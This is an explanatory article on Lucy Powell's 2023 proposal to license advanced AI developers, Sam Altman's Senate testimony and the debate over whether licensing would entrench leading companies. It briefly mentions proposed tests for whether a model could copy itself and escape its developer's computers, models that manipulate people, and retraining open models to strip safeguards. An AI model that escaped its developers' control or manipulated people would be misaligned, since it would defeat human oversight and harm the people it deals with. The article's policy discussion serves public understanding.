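# Reactions to Lucy Powell's AI licensing proposal and the regulatory capture debate

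## Powell's proposal and the British reaction in 2023

In June 2023 Lucy Powell, the Labour MP who was then the British opposition's digital spokesperson, proposed that companies should need a government licence to build advanced artificial intelligence. She meant large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and generate the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Britain had no such rule, and Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had chosen a lighter approach that March. Three weeks before Powell spoke, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and critics had replied that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Most of the arguments that bear on Powell's proposal come from that dispute, though few of the critics were talking about her.

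A licensing regime makes an activity illegal without a permit, which a regulator can refuse or withdraw. Registration is weaker because a company only has to fill in a form and can then carry on. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry influences the rules, or the people who enforce them, to serve its own interest rather than the public's. This can happen without bribery, for example when established companies (incumbents) ask for rules that they can afford to meet and newcomers cannot.

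### What Powell proposed

Powell set out the idea in an interview with the Guardian on 5 June, and Fox News carried the main quotations. She objected to "the lack of any regulation of the large language models" that other companies then use in many different tools. She wanted rules on how developers build, manage and control these models, and thought a company should need a licence "in order to build" them. She cited medicines and nuclear power as examples to follow. In Britain, both are regulated by arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that ministers set up but do not run from day to day. Powell also asked for stricter rules on training with large datasets, and for developers to be more open about the data they used.

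Powell named "bias, discrimination, surveillance" as harms and compared the likely economic disruption with the deindustrialisation of the 1970s and 1980s. On the same day, Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, warned in another interview that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". So Powell originally proposed the licence as part of a general case for an "active, interventionist government approach", rather than as a measure against catastrophe. She preferred regulating the technology to banning particular uses of it.

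Her two examples involve licences granted at different stages. A drug company needs a licence to sell a medicine, and by the time it applies, the drug exists and has been through trials. A nuclear operator needs a licence for the site before it installs a reactor there. A licence to build a model is closer to the nuclear case, which is harder to copy because the regulator would have to decide before anyone had trained the model and found out what it could do. The regulator could judge the developer's plans and precautions, but could hardly judge the model itself.

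Powell did not say which models would need a licence. The rule would need some threshold, because even a student can train a small language model on a single computer. A compute threshold would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A capability threshold would cover models that can do specified things, such as help to design a pathogen. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but it has to be tested, and a model can't be tested until after the regulator has decided whether to license building it. Powell also did not say what tests an applicant would have to pass, what a licence would cost or who would pay for the regulator.

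The developer of an open-weight model, often loosely called open source, publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Withdrawing a licence does little once other people have copies. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, discussed this problem in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), taken that October for a House of Lords inquiry. He said that with so many open-source models freely available to people at home, "we then get to the limits of what regulators can do", and that other kinds of law might have to deal with malicious users. Ostmann was talking about regulators in general and did not mention Powell, but a licensing body would have faced the same limit.

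The location of developers is a further problem. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, told the same committee that the most capable general-purpose systems would probably come from a small number of companies based outside the UK. Parliament cannot easily stop a company from training a model in California, so a British licence to build models would probably have had to become a licence to offer them to British users, which is closer to the medicines example.

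These gaps are fairly ordinary for a newspaper interview but big for a policy. They make it hard to say whether Powell's licence would have favoured the incumbents, because her words could describe either a permit that only four or five companies would ever need or one that every start-up would have to apply for.

### The BBC interview and Isabel Hardman

The day after the Guardian interview, Powell appeared on *The World at One*, a BBC radio news programme. *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck*, Isabel Hardman's article in The Spectator, described the interview as going badly. It is the only known piece of criticism to address the proposal under Powell's name. The presenter, Sarah Montague, asked why Labour had said so little about AI until then if it was so worried, and whether the government was already doing what Powell wanted, given that Sunak was on his way to discuss AI with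 President Biden. Powell replied that Sunak had come to the subject "quite late in the day". Asked how the regulatory framework would work, Powell said, "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework". She said she would quickly put together a group to work with the government on "guard rails", and again pointed to nuclear power and medicines as models. Later, Powell said she had asked a chatbot for jokes about the Conservative party, but it would not write any.

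Hardman saw this as part of Labour's wider habit of attacking policies by saying "we would do this better" without properly analysing the problem or giving a reason to think a Labour government would be more competent. She conceded that singling Powell out was perhaps unfair, since most MPs knew very little about AI, and called the subject "the new 3D printing of politics".

Very little of that is an objection to licensing. A better-briefed politician could have proposed the same idea and avoided nearly all of the article's criticism. Hardman offered no view on whether developers should need a permit, and she did not mention competition, the cost to small firms or regulatory capture. Montague's question about how the framework would function is the exception, because most of a licensing policy is settling who decides, on what evidence, and what happens after a refusal. Powell's answer was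 to hand that work to a group of experts. In 2023 many of the people who best understood the largest models worked for the companies that made them, so the membership of such a group could reasonably have raised concerns about capture, but nobody seems to have pressed Powell on it.

The news coverage was neutral. Cyber Daily's *AI development should require a license, says UK's Labour Party* (2023) reported Powell's remarks alongside Altman's call for government regulation, but drew no conclusion about whose interests a licence might serve. No minister or AI company is known to have replied to Powell by name.

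Labour did not push the idea hard. In a July speech to technology leaders, Powell called the government "confused, chaotic and slow" and concentrated on workers' rights, surveillance at work and training, according to the New Statesman's *Labour says government approach to AI leaves workers disadvantaged* (2023). The article does not mention licences.

### The government's position

Ministers had already set out their policy in a white paper (a formal statement of proposals) in March 2023. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The principles initially had no statutory force, so they gave regulators no new powers and developers no new duties. The white paper was aimed mainly at the use of models, as Birtwistle told the Lords, while Powell wanted to control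 how they were built.

Birtwistle illustrated this gap with the example of a medical device built on a foundation model, the British government's usual term for a large general-purpose model that other products rely on. The medicines regulator can require that the model not discriminate between patients when it is used in that device, but has no authority over the same model in a bank or a recruitment agency. He added that most other regulators have no power over the developer at all. This is probably the best argument in the British evidence for something like Powell's proposal, though Birtwistle was not defending her and his institute had taken no position on whether a new body should close the gap.

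A week after Powell's interview, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the government would address the most capable models by spending £100 million on an expert taskforce and hosting a global summit on AI safety. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. Sunak did not mention licences or Labour. The access was voluntary, so a company could presumably have withdrawn it. This is the main practical difference from a licensing regime, in which the regulator can withdraw a company's licence.

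The parties came closest to an exchange on 29 June, in the debate recorded in the House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), though neither side's closing speech mentioned licences. Closing for Labour, Alex Davies-Jones repeated that the white paper was out of date within months, and asked whether ministers had considered regulating foundation models directly. Paul Scully, the junior technology minister, answered that the white paper "remains very much in date because of its flexibility" and that industry supported it. He said the government had consulted more than 130 organisations in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so most of those conversations probably took place before the public had access to the models that worried Powell.

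Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science and technology committee, warned in the same debate that a very small number of companies could come to control the market. Training a competitive model takes large datasets and a great deal of computing power, and Clark said the need for computing power "can be a barrier to entry to smaller firms". On this account, incumbents already had an advantage that regulation had not created, though a licence might have added to it.

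Five days later Sunak himself brought up licensing when Clark questioned him in the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He listed safeguards the government might want, including watermarking, sharing information before a model's release, and "the reporting and licensing of large training runs". He was not answering Powell, but his phrase is more definite than anything in her interview, since a rule for "large" training runs implies a compute threshold. Sunak thought the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation". That may be true of reporting, which companies can agree to do, but it is hard to see how it could be true of licensing, because a regulator cannot forbid a training run without a law. When Clark pointed out that the companies were calling for legislation, Sunak replied that they wanted guard rails and that the early stages might not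 need a law.

A written parliamentary question asked what the government was doing to introduce the reporting and licensing Sunak had mentioned. Scully (2023) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 20 July, that new measures "could include" both, but that the government would first have to evaluate any proposal rigorously. For part of that summer, then, the government counted the licensing Powell had proposed in her interview among its own options, and the two front benches were closer than their speeches suggested.

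The licensing option faded in the autumn. On 2 November, as the Bletchley Park safety summit ended, Sunak said the government would not "rush to regulate", although he accepted that binding rules would probably be needed eventually. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reported his remarks and a promise of binding duties from Peter Kyle, by then Labour's technology spokesman, who did not mention a licence.

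### British industry

techUK, the trade association for the technology sector, was the obvious body to object to Powell's plan or to welcome it. It has around 1,000 members, about two-thirds of them small or medium-sized, and Powell spoke at its conference in June. No statement by techUK on the proposal has surfaced from that event, and its evidence to Parliament over the following months does not deal with licensing developers.

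In July, Neil Ross, techUK's associate director for policy, told the House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that the UK's approach "does seem to be the right one", certainly compared with the European Union's, so long as the regulators had enough money. He added that the opposition also saw technology as an opportunity, which was the closest he came to discussing Labour's policy. Katherine Holden, who led techUK's work on AI, went further before the Lords committee in October. She wanted each sector's regulator to decide what rules its field needed. Her members thought many regulators already had sufficient powers over large language models, and she asked for an in-depth review of the risks before anyone gave regulators more powers in "a knee-jerk response".

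techUK's preference for sector regulators is hard to reconcile with a central licence, but it doesn't establish that techUK opposed Powell's proposal. Holden agreed "completely" with Ostmann about the value of registries, audits and standards, shortly after Ostmann had described a proposal to make developers register their language models in a central database. Holden also wanted the central body coordinating the regulators to be independent of ministers and report almost directly to Parliament. An independent body and a register of models would have gone some way towards what Powell described, but they did not include the power to refuse permission, on which techUK took no recorded position. Its answers also don't show whether its large and small members would have disagreed about a licence, which would be the most useful thing to know when looking for signs of regulatory capture.

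Individual companies have left little written comment on the subject. *News reaction* (Anley, 2023) summarised the British security firm NCC Group's submission to the white paper consultation. The firm broadly supported regulation by sector and suggested ways to strengthen it.

The government replied to that consultation in February 2024 with the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond later wrote in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that the Sunak government would consider binding measures in certain circumstances but had no plans for them in the short term. PoliticsHome reported that ministers had set aside £100 million of existing funding, including £10 million to help regulators build expertise. Birtwistle had told MPs in July 2023 that regulators in comparable fields,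 where safety and critical infrastructure are at stake, have budgets of tens or even hundreds of millions of pounds a year, often funded by licensing regimes. Powell did not use this argument for licences, which also has a drawback, because a regulator that depends on fees from a handful of AI companies has a reason to keep those companies in business.

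## Altman's Senate testimony and the case for licensing

Several of the questions that Powell left open had already come up in Washington. On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. The three witnesses were Altman, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist well known for criticizing the AI of the day. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In his opening statement, before anyone had asked about licensing, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

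### What Altman asked for

Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when John Kennedy, a Republican senator, asked each witness for two or three specific rules in plain English. He first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Second, he proposed safety standards, with tests for dangerous capabilities that a model would have to pass before its developer released it. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from the company's computers. Third, he proposed independent audits, by experts outside both the company and the agency, of whether a model met the standards.

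Each part needs the others. The agency would need the tests to have good grounds for refusing a licence, and a company that failed them could release its model anyway if it didn't need a licence. Kennedy also asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend people who would be. His offer raises the same problem as Powell's expert group, because the companies would be helping to choose their own regulators.

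Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, asked Altman which models the law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, though it would have to change, for example by falling as developers found more efficient ways to train models. He preferred a capability threshold, which he said would be harder to do but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help to create new biological agents. He wanted a different framework for less capable models because he did not want to stop start-ups, individual researchers or the open-source community. He later told Peter Welch, another Democrat, that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, but that smaller developers would still need some rules because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

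Altman was less clear about when licensing should begin. He told Mazie Hirono that it was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. That fits badly with his example of persuasion as a threshold for licensing. Earlier in the hearing he had called the models' ability to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. A regulator who took the persuasion threshold literally might have concluded that models already on sale needed a licence, and nobody at the hearing asked him about this.

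### How Altman's proposal compares with Powell's

Powell and Altman both wanted a public body with the power to refuse licences, and both accepted nuclear power as a model for it. At the hearing, senators made the comparison. Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and when Welch said the same should apply to AI systems, Altman called it "a great analogy". Powell's other example, medicines, matches Marcus's proposal for a review like the US Food and Drug Administration's before a company offered a product to 100 million people. The company would have to make a safety case, a written argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would examine it. A monitoring agency could recall the product later. There is no evidence that Powell took the idea from Altman, and the comparisons were common enough by then that several people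 at one hearing used them.

Hardman reported that Powell's regulator would have been an arm's-length body, while Altman proposed a new federal agency. The more important difference is their reach. An American agency would have had jurisdiction over OpenAI and Google, while a British one would mostly have controlled what foreign companies could offer in Britain. Altman thought the United States could also set standards for other countries, because of its power over the companies and the supply of advanced chips. He cited the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

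Powell and Altman were also worried about different things. Powell named bias, discrimination and surveillance, which existing systems could cause or make worse. To deal with those harms, her licence would have had to cover models already in use in June 2023. Altman was thinking mainly of later, more powerful systems, so the licensing agency he proposed might not have required anything of OpenAI for some time.

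Altman's proposal was more detailed than Powell's. He offered two ways to set the licensing threshold and said who should fall below it, while Powell gave neither a threshold nor an exemption. On paper, his proposal was easier on small companies. But Altman's company would have held one of the licences, while Powell had no stake in any AI company. Although he told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which removes one motive, he still ran a business whose rivals would need the same permission. Marcus, who supported licensing, warned at the hearing that an agency could end up keeping out "the little players".

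### Why a licence rather than a fine

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most careful case for licensing. It considered how governments could control frontier models, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though their employers did not necessarily agree with it.

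Their argument depends heavily on how easily models spread. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave its parameters only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, users had posted the parameters on several websites. Competitors can also catch up without copying anything. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google DeepMind seems to have had a model that outperformed it on many tests. If a regulator waits for evidence of harm, people it cannot regulate may therefore already have the dangerous ability.

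Most regulation works after the event, through fines or lawsuits. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, preferred lawsuits, and asked why Congress should not just let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. A more basic problem is that damages cannot undo the worst harms, such as an epidemic. This makes the argument for licensing much stronger for Altman's examples than for Powell's. Discrimination, such as a hiring tool unfairly rejecting an applicant, is serious, but a regulator can usually find it, stop it and compensate the victims afterwards, so it is less obvious why a developer should need permission in advance.

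Licensing also requires a company to satisfy the regulator before it can go ahead, whereas under ordinary rules the regulator has to discover and prove a violation. Any delay in granting the licence costs the company money. Graham argued that a company has a strong incentive to behave if an agency can put it out of business. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, agreed that an agency might be needed but doubted that legal powers would be enough. Drawing on a career spent mostly in law enforcement, he warned that without money and scientific expertise, regulators would find the companies running "circles around them". He seems right, since the power to refuse a licence is of little use if nobody at the agency can tell a good application from a bad one.

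Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one. A release licence is like drug approval. They thought it might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally and test them on small groups first, and some models may never be meant for the public. A development licence would depend more on the company than on the model. It could require good security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. This partly answers the objection that a regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet. There are precedents in the United States, where people need permission to fly experimental aircraft or to keep certain dangerous pathogens, even for research.

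A development licence creates a problem for Altman's preferred threshold, since a company has to know before training whether it needs one. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a line at 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. A developer can work out that figure in advance, and anyone who can afford so much computation can probably afford to comply. But training methods improve, so models below the line become more capable each year, and somebody could further train an open-weight model that started below it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the line over time and placing some minimal rules on the open publication of models trained with ten or even a hundred times less computation, but they did not settle on a definition.

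They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other regulation looked inadequate, and said that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. No general-purpose model yet seemed to have the capabilities they feared, and the tests for those capabilities were immature.

Testing is the weakest point in the argument. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that new abilities can appear without warning and that nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything. If so, a dangerous model could pass its tests and get a licence. They proposed monitoring models after release and withdrawing them quickly if necessary, which is not possible with open-weight models. Although they called open publication of models potentially "an important public good", they thought it might be prudent to hold back the most dangerous ones until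 developers could show that release was safe. A licensing regime built on this reasoning would be hardest on open-weight developers, even if it exempted most of them at first.

Anderljung and colleagues also listed the dangers of their own proposal. A licensing regime could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and a government could abuse its control over the technology. Regulators would depend on private companies for expertise, which could bias the rules towards industry. They wrote that even an expert regulator can "increase the power of incumbents". They suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, a waiting period before officials could take jobs in the industry, and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing their position. These measures are sensible, but the paper gives most of them only a line or two. Some of the authors also worked for likely licence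 holders, which readers already suspicious of the industry's motives would notice.

### Microsoft, IBM and Google

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published a policy blueprint, *Governing AI* (2023). MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI* reported that the company endorsed Altman's recommendation of a new agency. Microsoft wanted licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune (2023). Its president, Brad Smith, made the same case at a techUK conference, where he compared powerful models with aeroplanes and cars, which have to pass a safety review, and said that a model "probably should get a licence", according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*.

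Microsoft continued to support licensing after the publicity faded. In July, Microsoft (2023) included support for a licensing regime in a list of voluntary commitments, and in September it backed the version in Blumenthal and Hawley's legislative framework in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). This support does not independently confirm that Altman was right, however, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, as CyberScoop pointed out, and the two companies therefore had largely the same interest in what happened to OpenAI's models.

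IBM disagreed from the start. Montgomery told the hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said "I don't think so". She said "some of them, potentially, yes" when asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools. By July IBM had hardened its position. It told the White House science office, in a submission reported by Axios, that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" for the many companies involved in supplying AI, and that every existing agency should be "an AI agency".

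Google took a similar position in comments to the US Commerce Department. It opposed a "Department of A.I." and wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which issues technical guidance, to advise each sector's regulators, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called this a hub-and-spoke model and argued that regulators need to understand the sector they oversee, OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* reported. This approach was close to the British government's policy at the time and very different from Powell's proposal.

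The industry was divided over licences. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted them, IBM and Google did not, and Meta had taken no position by July. Google's opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that licences were simply a way to protect the leading companies. Google was one of those companies and could easily have afforded to comply, and Altman had named it as a company the rules should cover, so it should have supported licences if they obviously benefited incumbents.

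But self-interest can also explain Google's position. The institute it wanted at the centre has no regulatory powers, so developers of general-purpose models might have faced fewer binding duties than under a licensing agency. IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses and had reason to worry about rules that affected every stage between developer and customer. A company's view of licensing probably depended on what it sold and which alternative it expected, so neither support nor opposition is strong evidence of whether licences would serve the public.

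Support in principle also required little commitment while there was no bill to vote on. Microsoft admitted that defining a highly capable model would be one of the first difficulties, and proposed a compute threshold until somebody found a better test. Hawley told Axios that he wanted something closer to a disclosure requirement, with some guard rails, which might have amounted to little more than registration. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expected companies to find fault with every specific proposal, as they had with social media bills. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI, according to Fortune (2025).

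## The argument that licences protect the leading companies

Critics of licensing use the term regulatory capture for two different worries. One is that the rules will be too demanding for newcomers to meet. The other is that the regulator will rely on the leading companies for its expertise, and so set rules light enough for them to carry on as before. Incumbents would gain in both cases, but the remedies differ. Exempting small developers would make demanding rules easier to bear, but it would not stop a regulator from letting OpenAI write its own tests.

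At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus used the term "regulatory capture" for rules that achieve little except keeping small companies out. The Verge quoted him as saying "it's more like greenwashing and nothing really happens". The Verge reported that Altman mentioned regulatory capture too, but he only described the burden on small firms, without using the term.

### Rules too heavy for newcomers

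A licence becomes a barrier to entry when its cost is fixed. In an invented example, the tests, audits, lawyers and security needed for a licence cost every applicant £5 million. That is 25% of the training budget for a developer with £20 million to spend, but 0.5% for one with £1 billion. The larger company could still gain overall if the rule removed a rival that would have taken more than £5 million of its business. A start-up may also run out of money while the regulator considers its application. Without a threshold, Powell's licence could have applied to the smaller developer as well as the larger one.

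The economist Joshua Gans, writing about Altman's proposal the day after the hearing, called it "about as classic a restriction on entry as you can get". He expected investors to be wary of a start-up that might never get a licence, particularly if incumbents had influenced the criteria. Start-ups that succeeded anyway could apply for a licence or sell themselves to a company that already had one, but the difficulty of applying would lower the price they could get. Competition law could not help, because the government would have created the restriction. Gans compared the likely result with biotechnology, where regulation by the Food and Drug Administration has given the big pharmaceutical companies a superior position. This is how licensing could reduce competition even if people kept founding start-ups. But few people would want drugs sold without approval, so the comparison identifies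 a drawback of licensing without settling whether the benefits outweigh it.

Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* focused on Altman's motive. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. In April 2023 a senior Google engineer, Luke Sernau, wrote in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, and that open-source developers "are lapping us". The memo leaked a few weeks before Altman testified. Techdirt reasoned that a law might protect OpenAI if technology would not. It also noted that Mark Zuckerberg had told senators in 2018 that he was open to more regulation of Facebook, so Altman's request was less unusual than senators suggested. This is a plausible account of why OpenAI might want licences, but the memo was one engineer's opinion, and Google opposed a licensing agency even though it would have had the same motive to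 support one.

Reacting to the hearing, people who ran smaller AI companies also objected to licences. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that a licence to train models would be "like requiring a license to write code" and would concentrate power. Emad Mostaque, then head of the London company Stability AI, told The Verge that "regulation invariably favours incumbents". A licence could have harmed both men's businesses, so they had as clear an interest in the outcome as Altman did.

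Free-market groups opposed Altman's proposal as part of a general dislike of new regulation. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued that a start-up would have a reason to stay small to avoid the compliance costs that came with success. It also warned that officials could use licences to control speech, and asked whether a conservative search engine would get one for its chatbot. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* similarly argued that OpenAI could keep its profits up more cheaply by having the government limit the number of competitors than by constantly improving ChatGPT. Patrick Hedger of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance made a more careful argument, which is better than most because it does not depend on Altman's motives. He told FOX Business that Altman might have some noble intentions, but that other companies able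 to afford compliance would take advantage of the rules anyway.

Five days after Powell's interview, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued against licensing in general in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They first objected that it would not work, because malicious developers would ignore the law and training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that anyone could train Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of the time, for under $1 million. Licensing might therefore delay such developers by a few years at most. They also objected that licensing would leave a few companies in control of the best models. Thousands of products built on one model would share its security flaws, and a job applicant whom that model rated poorly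 could be rejected by every employer using it.

These two objections are hard to reconcile, because a rule that nobody can enforce seems unlikely to keep competitors out. Both could be true if law-abiding start-ups obeyed the rule and criminals did not, and the public would then lose competition and gain little safety. That is more likely with cheap models than with frontier models, which need more chips than a developer could easily hide. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a rule limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought that enforcing it against unwilling developers would take extraordinary government powers.

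### Rules too light for the leaders

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was suspicious of the licensing schemes proposed at the hearing for almost the opposite reason, that licences might be too easy to get. She told The Verge that the schemes could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". Companies would say that they had a licence and knew the harms, then carry on without any real liability when their systems went wrong.

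Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, raised two separate concerns about Altman's proposal. In Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*, he said that OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow competitors that lack the money or lawyers to comply. He reserved the term regulatory capture for the second concern, that lawmakers will believe only AI companies know enough to write and enforce the rules. The companies can then "pick and choose what they want to be held accountable for" and how it is measured. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, gave The Verge an example of the danger. The facial recognition company Clearview AI had told police forces that its software was 100% accurate, a figure that experts said came from skewed tests. A regulator without its own experts could easily have accepted the figure and given it official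 approval.

Later academic work has mostly been about this dependence. Dickinson (2026), who argues against special laws for new technologies in *Law Proofing the Future*, identified two gaps in a regulator's knowledge. Agencies struggle to recruit specialists, and even a good specialist in government will not know how companies adjust their systems in use or weigh one aim against another. The regulator therefore asks the companies, which recommend their own practices as the standard. Competitors with different designs or less money may find that standard hard to meet. A regulator's ignorance can therefore also lead to heavy rules, if the burden falls only on competitors of the companies that advised it.

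Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators rushed it through to prevent a public vote on a stricter version, and relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. The law had vague definitions and exceptions that were useful to business. Yet Dickinson accepts that it gave people meaningful new rights. A partly captured law can therefore be better for the public than no law, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the real choice is between leaving the law alone and "whatever Google might wish the law to be".

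Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, also urged caution, arguing that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and that few authors had described the problem in detail. Dickinson, citing Metcalf, attributes this potential to how quickly the technology changes, how much more companies know than officials, and the concentration of most resources in a few firms. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that it has happened.

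Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts about how regulatory capture might happen. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems governments take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. The sample is small, but the answers complicate the argument against licences. If capture usually produces weak rules, a government's decision not to require licences could also be a sign of capture.

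AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate influence. The count indicates how often such influence appears in coverage of AI policy, but not how often it changed a rule.

### The Lords committee's warning

In Britain, the most official warning came from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, whose February 2024 report *Large language models and generative AI* called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". The committee was discussing AI policy as a whole, not Powell or licences. It described capture through lobbying, groupthink, and officials who lack technical knowledge and rely on a narrow group of private experts. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had warned the committee of "a very serious danger".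 The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, had warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims of risk.

The committee also looked at Ian Hogarth, the investor the government had chosen to lead its AI taskforce. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, and the government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in those building foundation models. The committee found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy, but it wanted the government to confirm publicly, within six months of such an appointment, that it had dealt with any conflicts of interest.

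It also proposed that departments and regulators measure how new policies affect competition, have people challenge their plans systematically, train officials in the technology, and publish proposed technical standards for consultation. When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, what his department was doing about capture, he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies and offered no stronger safeguards. His answer addressed the worry about heavy rules, but the committee had mostly been asking about officials' dependence on industry.

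The committee supported binding rules despite the risk of capture. It wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and called it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms.

### The open-source objection

Lower fees would not solve every problem that licensing creates for open-weight developers. The regulator must be able to hold a licence holder responsible for its model. OpenAI can take on that responsibility because it runs its models on computers it controls, so it can monitor customers, correct faults or switch a model off. The publisher of an open-weight model can't see or stop what other people do with their copies, which may include retraining the model to remove its safeguards. If the licence requires continuing control, the publisher can't honestly promise it.

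Axios reported this concern in July 2023, as Congress discussed licensing. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, was hesitant about any licence that let a handful of firms continue advanced research while shutting out most other developers. He said the company could be open about its model's performance, limitations and risks but could not know exactly how the wider community would use it. Before considering licences, he said, regulators needed to know exactly what they were measuring, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed more money to work that out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Meta's LLaMA the "canary in the coal mine", meaning that its treatment would be an early sign of how licensing would affect open models.

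British advocates made related points to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, though none of those the committee quoted was discussing Powell's licence. OpenUK, which represents people and companies in open technology, said that types of openness differ as much as cars and lorries do, so the rules had to be nuanced. Lawrence recalled that open-source software had helped Google compete with Microsoft in the early days of the internet. Brooks blamed weak competition policy for a market with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers", and wanted ministers to make open innovation and competition an explicit aim. The committee agreed about competition and said that new rules should not stifle low-risk open models, but declined to favour open models over closed ones.

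The objection depends on what the licence requires. Open-weight developers could meet a licence that only required them to test a model before release, protect it from theft and report the test results. Monitoring and recalling a model after release would be difficult for them, and both Marcus and Anderljung and colleagues wanted those conditions. But because nobody can reverse an open release, there is also good reason to check the model first. Camrose told the Lords that the government would be very much in favour of open models if they could stay at their existing level, but that it worried about what malicious people might do with the next generation. Evidence about what the models can do is needed to tell whether a rule that is hardest on open-weight developers protects incumbents or responds to a real difference in risk.

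### Replies to the critics

Altman answered the charge soon after the hearing. "Regulatory capture is bad," he wrote, according to FOX Business, and he repeated that the rules should spare small start-ups and open-source models below his capability threshold. This answers the charge well for companies building apps or modest models, but less well for a start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI, because the start-up would have to cross the threshold at some point. The threshold may also come to cover smaller firms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold over time, which would cover those developers sooner.

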